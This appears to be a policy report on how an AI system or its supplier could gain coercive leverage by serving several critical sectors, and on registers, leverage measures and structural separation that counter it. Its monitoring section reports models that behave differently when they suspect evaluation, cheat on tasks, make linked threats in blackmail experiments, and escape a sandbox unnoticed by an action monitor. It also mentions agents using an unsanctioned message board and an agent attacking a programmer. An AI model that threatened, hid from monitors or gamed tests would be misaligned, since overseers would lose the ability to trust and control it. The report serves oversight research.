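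Potential output means what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity. If it accepts a deal, it keeps a fraction 1 − x of that output. If talks fail, it is left with θ − γ. An AI that is indifferent to people will therefore accept a deal only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which means that

x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term is the leverage people have because the AI needs them, and the second is the leverage they have because they can harm it. Under Proposition 1, an indifferent AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if the two together exceed the share people need. The table shows the case in which people need a quarter, and assumes that a quarter is also enough to sustain the work the AI depends on.

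| AI's independence, θ | Leverage from being needed, 1 − θ | Cost of conflict needed, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Above 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Above 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0 | Above 0.25 |

Below an independence of 0.75, both sides can do better together than alone. Above it, any deal that leaves people as well off as before gives the AI less than it could have without people, so it would accept such a deal only to avoid conflict.

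If conflict would reduce a fully independent AI's output from a potential 100 to 70, the AI would rather give people 26 per cent of the resources and keep 74. If conflict would reduce its output only to 80, it would give up at most 20 per cent, which is less than people need.

People could get less than a quarter even if the condition is met. An AI with much greater bargaining power could offer them little more than they would have if talks failed. If people would lose half their former welfare in a conflict, they might accept a deal that left them far worse off than before AI.

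The same damage could also matter less to a more capable AI. If the AI's potential output doubled to 200 while people could still destroy only 30, γ would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. But if resources became eight times as productive in human hands instead of four, people would need to be able to destroy only an eighth of that output, so a γ of 0.15 would be enough again. Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent and harder to harm as its capability grows, but does not claim that the model proves this.

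Under Proposition 8, if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. For example, a data-centre owner who refused to host an AI system would have little power over it if a competitor would host it instead. Refusal would give leverage only if the owners acted together or a government controlled them all.

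The model treats the relationship between people and AI as a whole, so it cannot show whether an AI system would gain more by linking threats across two sectors than by making them separately. It does show what people would need to keep to resist either kind of threat.

### Whether such an AI would need to bargain

An AI system strong enough to shut down a country's grid and banks, and to survive the response, might simply take what it wanted. Mohseni cites a related point by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. Their argument for giving AI systems the right to make contracts does not cover the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

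In Mohseni's model, this objection fully holds only when the AI is completely independent and would lose nothing in a conflict. A completely independent AI that would lose 5 per cent of its potential output in a conflict would still give people up to 5 per cent of the resources to avoid one. That would be far too little if people needed a quarter of the resources, but the AI would still have a reason to make the deal.

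Stopping a service also requires much less power than taking over what the target controls. An AI system that screens bank transfers could halt them, but it couldn't award itself a contract to run the grid. Only the government could do that, and the system would have to persuade, deceive or threaten it. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government also tried to get the company's agreement first, even though Hegseth believed he might be able to compel it to provide its services.

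The objection is stronger when an AI system could act secretly, for example by altering procurement records to give itself the contract. Linked threats therefore make most sense for a system that can stop services but cannot secretly get what it wants or survive without human help. The people who control such a system's chips and power could still retaliate if they were willing to lose its services while they replaced it.

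## Monitoring reliance on AI and measuring the leverage it gives

A government can resist a threat to withdraw an AI system if it can bear the losses until it has a replacement. The information it needs to judge this is scattered across thousands of contracts and emergency plans. Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom have begun to collect some of this information, though mainly to guard against accidents.

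### What an overseer needs to know

Suppose one AI system controls a country's water pumps and routes calls on its phone network. If the system stops running the pumps, the water company sends engineers to work them by hand and directs the engineers by phone. This plan works unless the phones fail at the same time.

An overseer, such as a regulator or a security ministry, would need to know which AI systems serve which sectors, even when customers buy them through different software firms. It would also need to know what those systems run on, since two unrelated systems in one data centre can fail together. It would have to estimate realistically how long each customer would take to install a replacement, and check whether each customer's fallback depends on the same supplier.

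Contracts can reveal suppliers and some of their subcontractors. They are unlikely to reveal that a water company's emergency plan depends on a phone network's AI system, because the water company may not know this.

### The EU's register of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that the law covers any outside company that supplies financial firms with services such as cloud computing, software or data analytics. A developer that sells a bank access to an AI model would therefore normally belong in the bank's register.

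On the register's standard form, a bank has to state which of its functions a service supports. For the most important services, it also has to state how hard the provider would be to replace, whether the bank has an exit plan, and which subcontractors the service relies on. These entries cover much of what determines the withdrawal cost, but they are the bank's own judgements, and a bank that has never tried to switch providers may underestimate how hard it would be.

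ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's financial supervisors used the registers to choose the 19 companies on their first list of critical providers. They considered how important each provider was to the financial system and how easily customers could replace it, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Companies on the list must analyse their risks every year and accept on-site inspections. PayTechLaw expected about 30 supervisors to oversee them.

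The list included Google Cloud and Microsoft, whose parent companies develop AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some other companies missing from the list could have met the criteria. It cites an outage, on the day supervisors published the list, that showed how much financial firms depend on their suppliers' suppliers. Supervisors may be able to reach such companies only indirectly, by examining how the listed providers manage their subcontractors.

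### The UK's critical third parties

The UK regime grew out of worries about cloud computing. HM Treasury (2024) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee began monitoring the risk from outside suppliers in 2017. By 2021 the committee had concluded that reliance on a few of them could threaten financial stability unless regulators gained more direct oversight. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the regime came into force in January 2025.

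The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank of England and two other financial regulators jointly oversee them. The first four designations, all of cloud and technology companies, took effect on 13 July 2026. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists what regulators can now require of them, including self-assessments, tests of how they would cope with particular failures, and reviews by outside experts. Banks remain responsible for managing the risks of relying on these companies.

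None of the four is primarily an AI model developer. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The July designations met the part of that request about cloud providers. More may follow, since Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes them as part of a rolling programme.

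A company could pass every test of its ability to recover from failures and still threaten to withdraw a service. One UK rule requires a designated company to plan for the orderly end of any service that matters to the whole financial system, including its transfer to another provider where relevant. This would make it harder to threaten a sudden withdrawal, provided that regulators could enforce the rule against a foreign supplier during a dispute.

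### Incident reports and agent identifiers

Incident reports can reveal dependencies that nobody recorded in advance. Under DORA, a financial firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and send a fuller report within three days. The UK regime requires the designated suppliers themselves to report incidents to regulators and affected firms.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents, including "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The Microsoft outage of November 2026 would probably not have qualified even if an AI model had caused it, because the company restored its services within days. An overseer interested in leverage would also want reports of temporary failures, since they reveal who relies on whom.

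Another proposal is to identify AI agents individually. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, considered identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents have done. Some companies have since built identifiers for narrower purposes, such as the system Visa introduced in October 2025 to help online shops recognise approved shopping agents.

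An identifier could show the water company and the phone network that their agents are copies of one model, but not whether anyone could give orders to both copies, which would make them an integrated system. An overseer would have to learn that from the contracts and from how the supplier had set up the software. Neither DORA's register nor the UK regime tracks individual agents.

### What a register for one sector misses

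The water company and the phone network are not financial firms, so they do not file registers under DORA. The EU's main cybersecurity law for other sectors, the NIS2 Directive, makes essential companies manage the risks from their suppliers, but it has no equivalent register. Financial supervisors could therefore know a lot about an AI supplier's banking customers without learning that the supplier also runs the water company's pumps.

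Designating suppliers as critical one sector at a time creates another gap. A supplier that served a tenth of the firms in each of six sectors might not count as critical in any of them. But if it threatened all six sectors at once, a government would have to consider the six losses together.

Regulators could combine registers from different sectors if the registers used the same codes for suppliers and models. Company codes alone would not be enough, since one company can sell several models and one model can reach customers through many companies. Publishing the combined register could strengthen the threats it was meant to reveal, because it would show a supplier or a foreign government where a withdrawal would do the most harm.

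SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes ARI's proposal to give AI that designation in the United States. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would lead efforts to secure models, data centres and specialised hardware. Choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already play large parts in AI policy. The designation would help protect AI suppliers from attack, but it would not by itself produce a record of who depends on them.

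In a December 2026 study for Carnegie, Pendleton and colleagues propose that companies and all branches of US federal and state government use established methods for safely adopting risky technologies when they adopt AI in critical infrastructure. They think investment in AI is now strong enough to cover the cost of making these systems more resilient, but that this opportunity will not last. Kolasky's separate proposal for mapping and stress tests would provide much of the information an overseer lacks.

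They address resilience rather than coercion, but the two overlap. A working fallback reduces the harm from losing an AI system, whether the system breaks or the supplier switches it off. The main difference is that a supplier can choose when to withdraw the system, so a fallback that copes with most accidental failures might still be inadequate against a threat made during a drought.

### A measure of emergent leverage

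The following measure is a construction from the theory of joint threats, and its figures are invented. It estimates how much more a supplier could demand by linking two services. Let sector 1 be water and sector 2 be phones. As before, the withdrawal cost is

L = (h − f) × T + s,

where h is the daily harm without a fallback, f is the part the fallback prevents, T is the number of days until a replacement works, and s is the cost of installing it.

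| | h | f | T | s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, if only water stops | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Phones, if only phones stop | 1.0 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Water, if both stop | 1.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Phones, if both stop | 1.0 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 7 |

L(1) is therefore 4, L(2) is 7, and L(1,2) is 13 + 7 = 20. The interaction is the extra harm from losing both services together:

L(1,2) − L(1) − L(2) = 20 − 4 − 7 = 9.

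The interaction comes entirely from the engineers' phones. Without them, the water company's fallback prevents 0.9 less harm a day for ten days. If the company gave its engineers radios that did not depend on the AI system, L(1,2) would fall to 11 and the interaction would be zero.

Replacement times can also interact. Suppose only one team of specialists can install new systems, so that replacing both takes 15 days. Without the radios, L(1,2) would then be 29 and the interaction 18. An overseer who asked each customer separately how long it would need might be told ten days by both and miss the longer time needed to replace both systems.

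Linkage can still help the supplier when the interaction is zero, because one service may have slack. Suppose the government loses 1 by meeting the supplier's existing demands over water and 7 by meeting those over phones. The supplier is already getting all it can from the phones but has slack of 3 in water. It now wants a further concession over the phones.

| | Engineers use phones | Engineers use radios |
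|---|---|---|
| L(1,2) | 20 | 11 |
| Interaction | 9 | 0 |
| Cost of existing demands | 8 | 8 |
| Largest further demand over phones, separate threat | 0 | 0 |
| Largest further demand over phones, joint threat | 12 | 3 |

Once the engineers have radios, a joint threat could still make the government concede up to 3. If the supplier already demanded 4 in water, the joint threat would gain nothing. In this example, the gain from linking the threats is the interaction plus the slack in water, so the overseer should report both figures.

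Estimating slack means finding out what the target already gives up to keep each service. The price is a start, but the target may also have agreed to an exclusive contract or given the supplier access to data, and either may be a bigger concession than the payment. A very cheap contract for a service the customer would struggle without deserves attention, even though it is a good deal for the customer, because it may leave the supplier with a lot of slack.

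The interaction is harder to estimate than any single loss because it is calculated from three estimates, whose errors can add up. If each could be wrong by 2 in either direction, the interaction could be wrong by 6. With the radios, the overseer could then estimate an interaction of zero when the true value is 6. The largest further demand is less uncertain because it depends only on L(1,2) and the cost of the existing demands. If the overseer knows that cost exactly, the largest further demand could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Looking directly for shared fallbacks and shared repair teams is often a better way to find interactions than calculating them from three uncertain totals.

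The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of sectors. Six sectors can form 57 different groups of two or more. An overseer could not investigate all of these groups equally, but it could begin with sectors whose emergency plans rely on each other.

These figures are an upper limit on what the supplier could demand, because they leave out the government's doubts about the threat and the supplier's own losses from carrying it out.

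### How this compares with other measures

The closest published measure comes from economists who study how countries pressure each other. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues define a hegemon's power over a country as the profit the country's firms would lose without the inputs the hegemon controls. They apply this measure to coalitions as well as single states, and find that China's power comes mostly from trade in goods, while finance is an important source of American power.

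Their measure resembles L because it is based on what the target would lose. It also reflects how much small alternatives can weaken a supplier. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services had fallen from 94 to 84 per cent. Clayton and colleagues estimate that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, and think it helps explain why the financial sanctions had a limited effect.

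Applying their measure to AI would require data on what each firm buys and how easily it could switch. The trade figures used in estimates for countries would miss a great deal, because a factory may stop without a cheap software subscription that barely registers in spending data. The profit that firms would lose also excludes harm to people who are not the firms' customers, such as patients in a hospital without water.

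Measures of network centrality need less data because they describe only a supplier's position. Degree centrality counts how many others a node connects to directly. Betweenness centrality counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others, so it comes closer to identifying a chokepoint. Suppose one AI supplier serves 40 offices that could each switch to another supplier in an afternoon, and another serves only the water company and the phone network. The second supplier could do far more damage by leaving, even though its degree centrality is lower.

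Centrality is still useful for deciding which suppliers to examine. An overseer could map the connections between suppliers and customers, then estimate withdrawal costs for the most central suppliers. It would also need to estimate them for any supplier that a few essential services depend on, even if that supplier has few connections.

All of these measures describe power that a supplier may never use. Actual threats are difficult to detect because a target that gives in quietly leaves little evidence. Clayton and colleagues used a language model to search company documents and found about 30,000 that discussed the effects of tariffs, sanctions or export controls. A similar search could look for companies that mention pressure from AI suppliers, but it would miss private firms and any company that did not want to admit it had given in.

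### Switching systems off to see what happens

The most direct way to estimate how much harm losing a service would cause is to turn it off temporarily under controlled conditions. Lithuania ran a similar test in April 2023, when its power grid still belonged to a system run from Russia, which kept the electricity's frequency steady. The grid operator disconnected the country from that system for about ten hours and found that it could keep the grid stable on its own. In February 2025 all three Baltic states left the Russian system permanently, ran their grids independently for about a day, and then joined the grid of continental Europe.

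Lithuania's 2023 exercise was good evidence that its fallback worked for ten hours on a day it had chosen, but much weaker evidence about a sudden cut-off in midwinter. A similar test of an AI system would usually give staff time to prepare, so it would tend to overestimate f, the harm the fallback prevents. Unannounced tests would be more realistic but more dangerous.

Banks often use stress tests, in which they work through an imagined failure. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would respond to a cyberattack that damaged the databases of their core systems. It also required 28 of them to run a recovery test and provide evidence of the results. The central bank found that most banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve. In particular, it told banks to properly assess their dependence on critical technology suppliers and adequately estimate the losses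 from an attack.

Those weaknesses affect the figures an overseer would need for L(1) and L(2), and the test covered only one sector. Estimating L(1,2) requires an exercise that stops both services at once. In the earlier example, the water company would pass a test that switched off only its pumps, and the phone company would pass a test of only its own network. The shared weakness would appear when the engineers arrived at the pumps and could not reach headquarters.

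A safer version would leave the AI system running but forbid staff to use its output. Engineers could work the pumps at one station by hand for a day, using only equipment that would still work if the phones failed. The overseer could then measure how much water they delivered and how many people they needed, and use the results to estimate the effect of losing the AI system across the whole country. The test would still miss problems that appear only at scale, such as a shortage of engineers.

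### Whether the model would use its position

None of these methods measures whether an AI system would make a threat. The withdrawal cost depends on how customers would cope without the system, so it would be the same if the system were entirely obedient. This makes it useful when a company or government holds the leverage, because testing the model reveals little about what its owners would do.

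If the AI system itself might hold the leverage, an overseer also needs to test its behaviour. The blackmail experiments showed that models can make linked threats in artificial situations. A more relevant test would put a model in charge of two services, give it a reason to want a concession, and measure how often it linked the two. This is difficult because current models often suspect that they are being tested.

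*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

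A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently as a result. Anthropic tried to identify when such suspicion affected behaviour by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) discusses this finding in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, but objects that the company gave little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

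In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task.

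Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

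That may explain part of peralice's result, since the added line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark. It could also affect tests of linkage, because a model that guesses that researchers are looking for threats might make none, while one that thinks they are testing its negotiating skill might make more than usual.

Test results could be much less informative if a model suspects it is being tested. If a model makes no threats in 300 independent runs, its true rate of making threats is probably below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But suppose it suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 12 runs would then be informative, and its true rate when it does not suspect a test could be as high as 22 per cent. This is a worst case, because many models that suspect a test behave no differently.

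Researchers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated work inside an AI company so realistically that models could barely distinguish the transcripts from real use. Even so, when Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research in later tests, AISI said it could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected their behaviour. The experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether staged temptations provide any meaningful evidence.

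Overseers can also monitor AI systems in use, usually by having another model check their actions and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable too. In one AISI experiment, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

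A linked threat, unlike a secret escape, works only if the target hears it. A monitor that read a system's messages to a ministry would therefore have a good chance of spotting an explicit demand, even if the system had left it out of its written reasoning. The monitor might miss a veiled warning that looked like an ordinary maintenance notice, or preparation such as copies of the model agreeing on a plan.

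## Keeping AI systems in different sectors separate

If an overseer finds that two essential services depend on one AI system, it could require a different supplier for each. This would be a form of structural separation, which bars one company or system from operating in certain sectors or layers at the same time. Governments have imposed such rules on railroads, banks and telephone companies, mostly to stop them from favouring their own businesses or taking undue risks. The rules were not mainly meant to prevent linked threats, so applying this history to AI is an inference.

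### Railroads, banks and telephones

By 1900 a few American railroads had captured the market for anthracite coal. Independent mines complained that the railroads would not give them enough wagons to get their coal to customers. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) describes how Congress responded in 1906 with the commodities clause, which forbade railroads to carry goods they had produced or had an interest in. Lobbying kept oil pipelines out of the law and won an exemption for timber.

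The railroads looked for ways around the clause, such as moving their mines into separate companies that they still controlled. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1915, the president of the coal company was also vice-president of the railroad, and the contract between the two effectively stopped the coal company from dealing with anyone else. By the 1920s the courts treated any common control as a violation. Railroads still dominated the coal trade, partly because J.P. Morgan and other large banks had gained control of both businesses. Some observers doubted that the clause had worked.

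The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from issuing and selling securities. According to *Prelude to Glass-Steagall*, congressional hearings after the 1929 crash revealed that banks in both businesses had used deceptive practices to sell high-risk securities. *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1994) tested whether this was a general pattern by comparing securities that commercial banks and investment banks had sold before the Act. It found no evidence that commercial banks had fooled the public into buying worse securities. Investors seem to have allowed for the banks' conflict of interest. Both findings could be true, since a comparison of averages can miss serious abuses at a few banks.

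Some banks had already separated their lending and securities businesses internally. *Organization Structure and Credibility* (Kroszner and Rajan, 1995) found evidence that banks got higher prices for securities when they kept the staff who sold them separate from those who made loans. An AI supplier might likewise separate its services voluntarily to win customers' trust, but only if customers could check that the separation was real.

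The best evidence on the effects of separation comes from the break-up of AT&T. Its Bell System ran more than 85 per cent of local telephone services, and competitors complained that it would not connect their equipment or long-distance calls to its local networks. A settlement with the Justice Department separated the local companies from the rest of the business in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares patents in Bell's fields with patents in similar fields where Bell was not active. Patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval, 7 to 31 per cent). Bell's own patenting fell by about 24 per cent, but it produced as many important patents as before.

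The economist Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, reviewed the leading American break-ups and found very little evidence that they had increased competition or lowered prices, except in AT&T's case. He argued that a simple rule giving competitors access to the local networks would have achieved as much as the AT&T break-up did. Companies filed 35 to 40 requests a year for exemptions from the AT&T settlement in its first eight years, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Crandall had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting a break-up order.

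Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that regulators had spent more than 60 years trying to open Bell's markets by other means. However, the settlement also required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access, so the patent figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the break-up itself.

### The case for separation and the case against

Khan argues that separation removes a company's ability and incentive to abuse its position, so regulators do not have to catch each abuse. When the Federal Communications Commission kept telephone companies' data-processing businesses separate in the 1970s, it said that favouritism could be so subtle that even the injured party might not notice. Linked threats would also be hard for regulators to detect if targets gave in quietly. Khan also finds that lawmakers used separation to keep essential services stable and to prevent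 too much power from collecting in one place.

Her own proposal would do little about linkage between unrelated sectors. It would stop a dominant platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it, but not from entering markets unrelated to the platform. One company could therefore both schedule a country's power stations and screen its bank transfers.

A closer precedent is the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, which barred banking groups from owning most other kinds of business. Congress worried about the power of a company that controlled both credit and commerce. The Act initially applied only to groups with two or more banks. By 1970 the six largest American banks had each formed a holding company with only one bank, and Congress had to extend the Act to cover them.

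Economists' main objection is that companies often combine activities because doing so makes them more efficient. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade 2007) reviewed studies of companies that own successive stages of production. Lafontaine and Slade were somewhat surprised by how strongly the evidence suggested that such combinations usually benefit consumers as well as the companies. They also found that restrictions on who could own retail networks usually hurt consumers. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp argues that breaking up firms with large economies of scale and scope harms consumers and most suppliers.

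These studies do not count what a government might lose because of a threat, and they mostly concern successive stages of one industry. The objection may still apply strongly to AI. Training a model costs far more than supplying it to another sector, so a rule requiring a separate model for each sector would make customers pay for much of the same work several times.

### Separation at each layer

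According to the earlier analysis of AI systems as bargainers, a linked threat requires a shared aim, knowledge of the other sector, a way to act together and a willingness to threaten. The table lists the inferred effects of separation at each layer on these requirements for a supplier of both grid scheduling and payment screening.

| Layer | Rule | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
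| Ownership | Different companies supply the two services | One company's ability to stop both | A shared model or cloud provider, and a government with authority over both companies |
| Model | Each service uses a different model | Aims that copies share through common training | An owner who can give orders to both |
| Access rights | No agent can control both services | A single agent's ability to stop both | Separate agents acting together, and staff with wider access |
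| Memory and data | Neither system can see the other's records or messages | An agent's knowledge of the other sector | The owner's knowledge, and decisions that copies reach separately |
| Cloud provider | The services run in different companies' data centres | One cloud company's ability to stop both | The owner and the model's developer |

None of these rules makes a holder less willing to threaten.

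Two companies that use the same model remain linked, because its developer might be able to stop both services, or a government could order the developer to do so. Running open-weight copies on their own computers would avoid this, but the copies would still share any aims and flaws from their training.

Two services that run on different models are still linked if the same company owns both. Even if the models never agree on a plan, the company's chief executive could order staff to stop both services.

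Separating access rights and memory by sector is probably the most useful way to guard against threats by the AI system itself, and it does not require breaking up a company. These limits work only if the agents cannot change them or find another way to communicate, as agents did through the unsanctioned message board at OpenAI.

Internal limits are much weaker against the company that set them, because it can remove them. Khan doubts that information barriers inside a company are enough, since they need close monitoring, which American competition agencies have neglected. The FCC required a stricter separation, in which a telephone company's data-processing business had to have its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. A parent company could still give orders to both businesses under that rule.

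When a government holds the coercive power, a customer may achieve nothing by dividing the work between two of that government's own companies. The customer would need suppliers from countries that are unlikely to act together, or systems it can run without either supplier.

### Many bounded services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed limiting AI systems by design. He argued that a large collection of AI services could do the same range of work as a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals, the form many writers had expected advanced AI to take. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together, the services could also develop new ones.

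On a power grid, for example, one service might forecast tomorrow's demand, another propose a schedule, and a third check it for errors. None would need a goal that depended on who won the next contract. Drexler also argued that developers could make it difficult for AI systems to collude by giving them different knowledge, abilities and roles.

His proposal would make it harder for an AI system to bargain on its own behalf, but it would not stop a company that owned the forecasting, scheduling and screening services from withdrawing them all.

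Critics object that integrated agents will outcompete bounded services. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents are more useful because they can act without waiting for people, and can become more capable by choosing what to learn and which calculations to make. A grid operator whose agent could forecast, schedule and order repairs might respond to a fault faster than one whose staff had to approve each step. Drexler expected people to build agents, but thought they would be one kind of product among many and that advanced AI did not depend on them.

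Agents deployed in 2026 support parts of both positions. The leading developers sell general models, and a single model may serve a bank, a hospital and an army. But customers often give each copy a narrow job with its own instructions and tools, so the copies can work much like Drexler's services. The boundaries between copies then depend on access rights and memory, not on the model, so a customer can remove them by changing the settings. OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer's reputation, shows why customers might do so, because an agent with broad access to its user's tools can do more.

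*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that AI systems already decide on loans and coordinate logistics with little human involvement. It proposes treating some of these systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. Checks and balances are relevant to linked threats because constitutions separate powers partly so that no one can use all of them together. But constitutions give those powers to institutions run by different people, whereas two AI agencies could run copies of the same model.

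### Milder measures

Separating suppliers limits which services each can withdraw, but a supplier can still make demands in other sectors. In the earlier example, losing the grid system would do the government 10 units of harm and losing payment screening 2, while granting the grid contract would do 3 and opening the bank records 6. Separate suppliers that kept to their own sectors could not win the records. But the grid supplier could demand both the records and its contract, because meeting both demands would do 9 units of harm, still less than losing the grid system.

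Reducing the loss from a withdrawal deals with this problem more directly. The earlier formula for the grid was

L(1) = (h − f) × T + s = (0.50 − 0.05) × 20 + 1 = 10.

A portability rule, which makes suppliers help customers move their data and work elsewhere, could reduce the replacement time T and the switching cost s. If it halved both, L(1) would fall to 5. An independent fallback that raised f from 0.05 to 0.30 would have the same effect. The next table shows the effect of combining either measure with separation.

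| Arrangement | Largest loss one supplier can threaten | Concessions it could win |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, L(1) = 10 | 12 | Both |
| Separate suppliers, L(1) = 10 | 10 | Both |
| One supplier, L(1) = 5 | 7 | Either one, but not both |
| Separate suppliers, L(1) = 5 | 5 | The grid contract only |

In this example, keeping the systems separate protects the bank records only if the government has also made the grid system easier to lose. With both a portability rule and a fallback, L(1) would fall to 2.5, and a separate grid supplier could not win even the grid contract.

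A fallback works no matter who makes the threat. Portability helps only if another supplier is available, and switching may take too long in an emergency.

Using several suppliers in each sector can also reduce the loss, but only if the remaining suppliers have enough spare capacity to take over and do not depend on the same model or data centre. The FCC refused to let telephone companies use their spare computing capacity to sell data processing, partly so that the capacity would be available as a backup. A regulator could similarly require companies that supply AI to essential services to keep some computing power in reserve, though customers would have to pay for it.

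An anti-tying rule would forbid a supplier to make service in one sector depend on terms in another. It would cover the grid supplier that demands bank records, even if that supplier had no business in payments. Congress has had a similar rule for American banks since 1970, which bars them from making a loan conditional on the customer buying certain other services.

A broad ban would also prevent useful deals, such as a discount for a ministry that buys two services together. A narrower rule could allow discounts but forbid a supplier from withdrawing or degrading an existing service because of a dispute in another sector. The supplier could still claim a different reason for the withdrawal, such as a security problem, and a court might take months to rule on the claim. Requiring the supplier to continue the service until then would make that excuse less useful. These rules would not bind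 a foreign government that ordered the supplier to stop.

### Current law and proposals

The European Union has begun to apply portability rules to cloud companies. On 8 December 2026, the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest digital platforms (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The Commission described both as important gateways for industries including healthcare, finance, travel and retail, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). It also found that proprietary technical features made switching providers difficult, as Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports.

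The two companies have six months to comply. They must make data more portable and let customers switch between the software services offered through their clouds, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026). Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Another investigation is still examining how well the Act suits cloud computing. *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (The News International, 2026) reports that the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has also signalled more investigations into AI and cloud services, as well as rules requiring providers to let customers use competitors at the same time.

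These obligations could reduce the time and cost of leaving a cloud provider. They do not require providers to separate their services by sector, so Amazon and Microsoft may continue to serve hospitals, banks and shops from the same data centres. These designations also do not cover AI models as such, so a bank that moved to a new cloud could remain just as dependent on its model's developer.

American proposals go further. In December 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a split, modelled on Glass–Steagall, between AI infrastructure and AI systems. Her framework would also require federal charters and safety testing (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests several separations, such as keeping cloud companies out of the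 AI model market or model developers out of other AI-related markets.

Such proposals draw on a broader argument about market power. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) points to concentration both within and across the layers of the AI supply chain. An earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), warned that monopoly in these layers could threaten national security and resilience as well as cause the usual competition problems.

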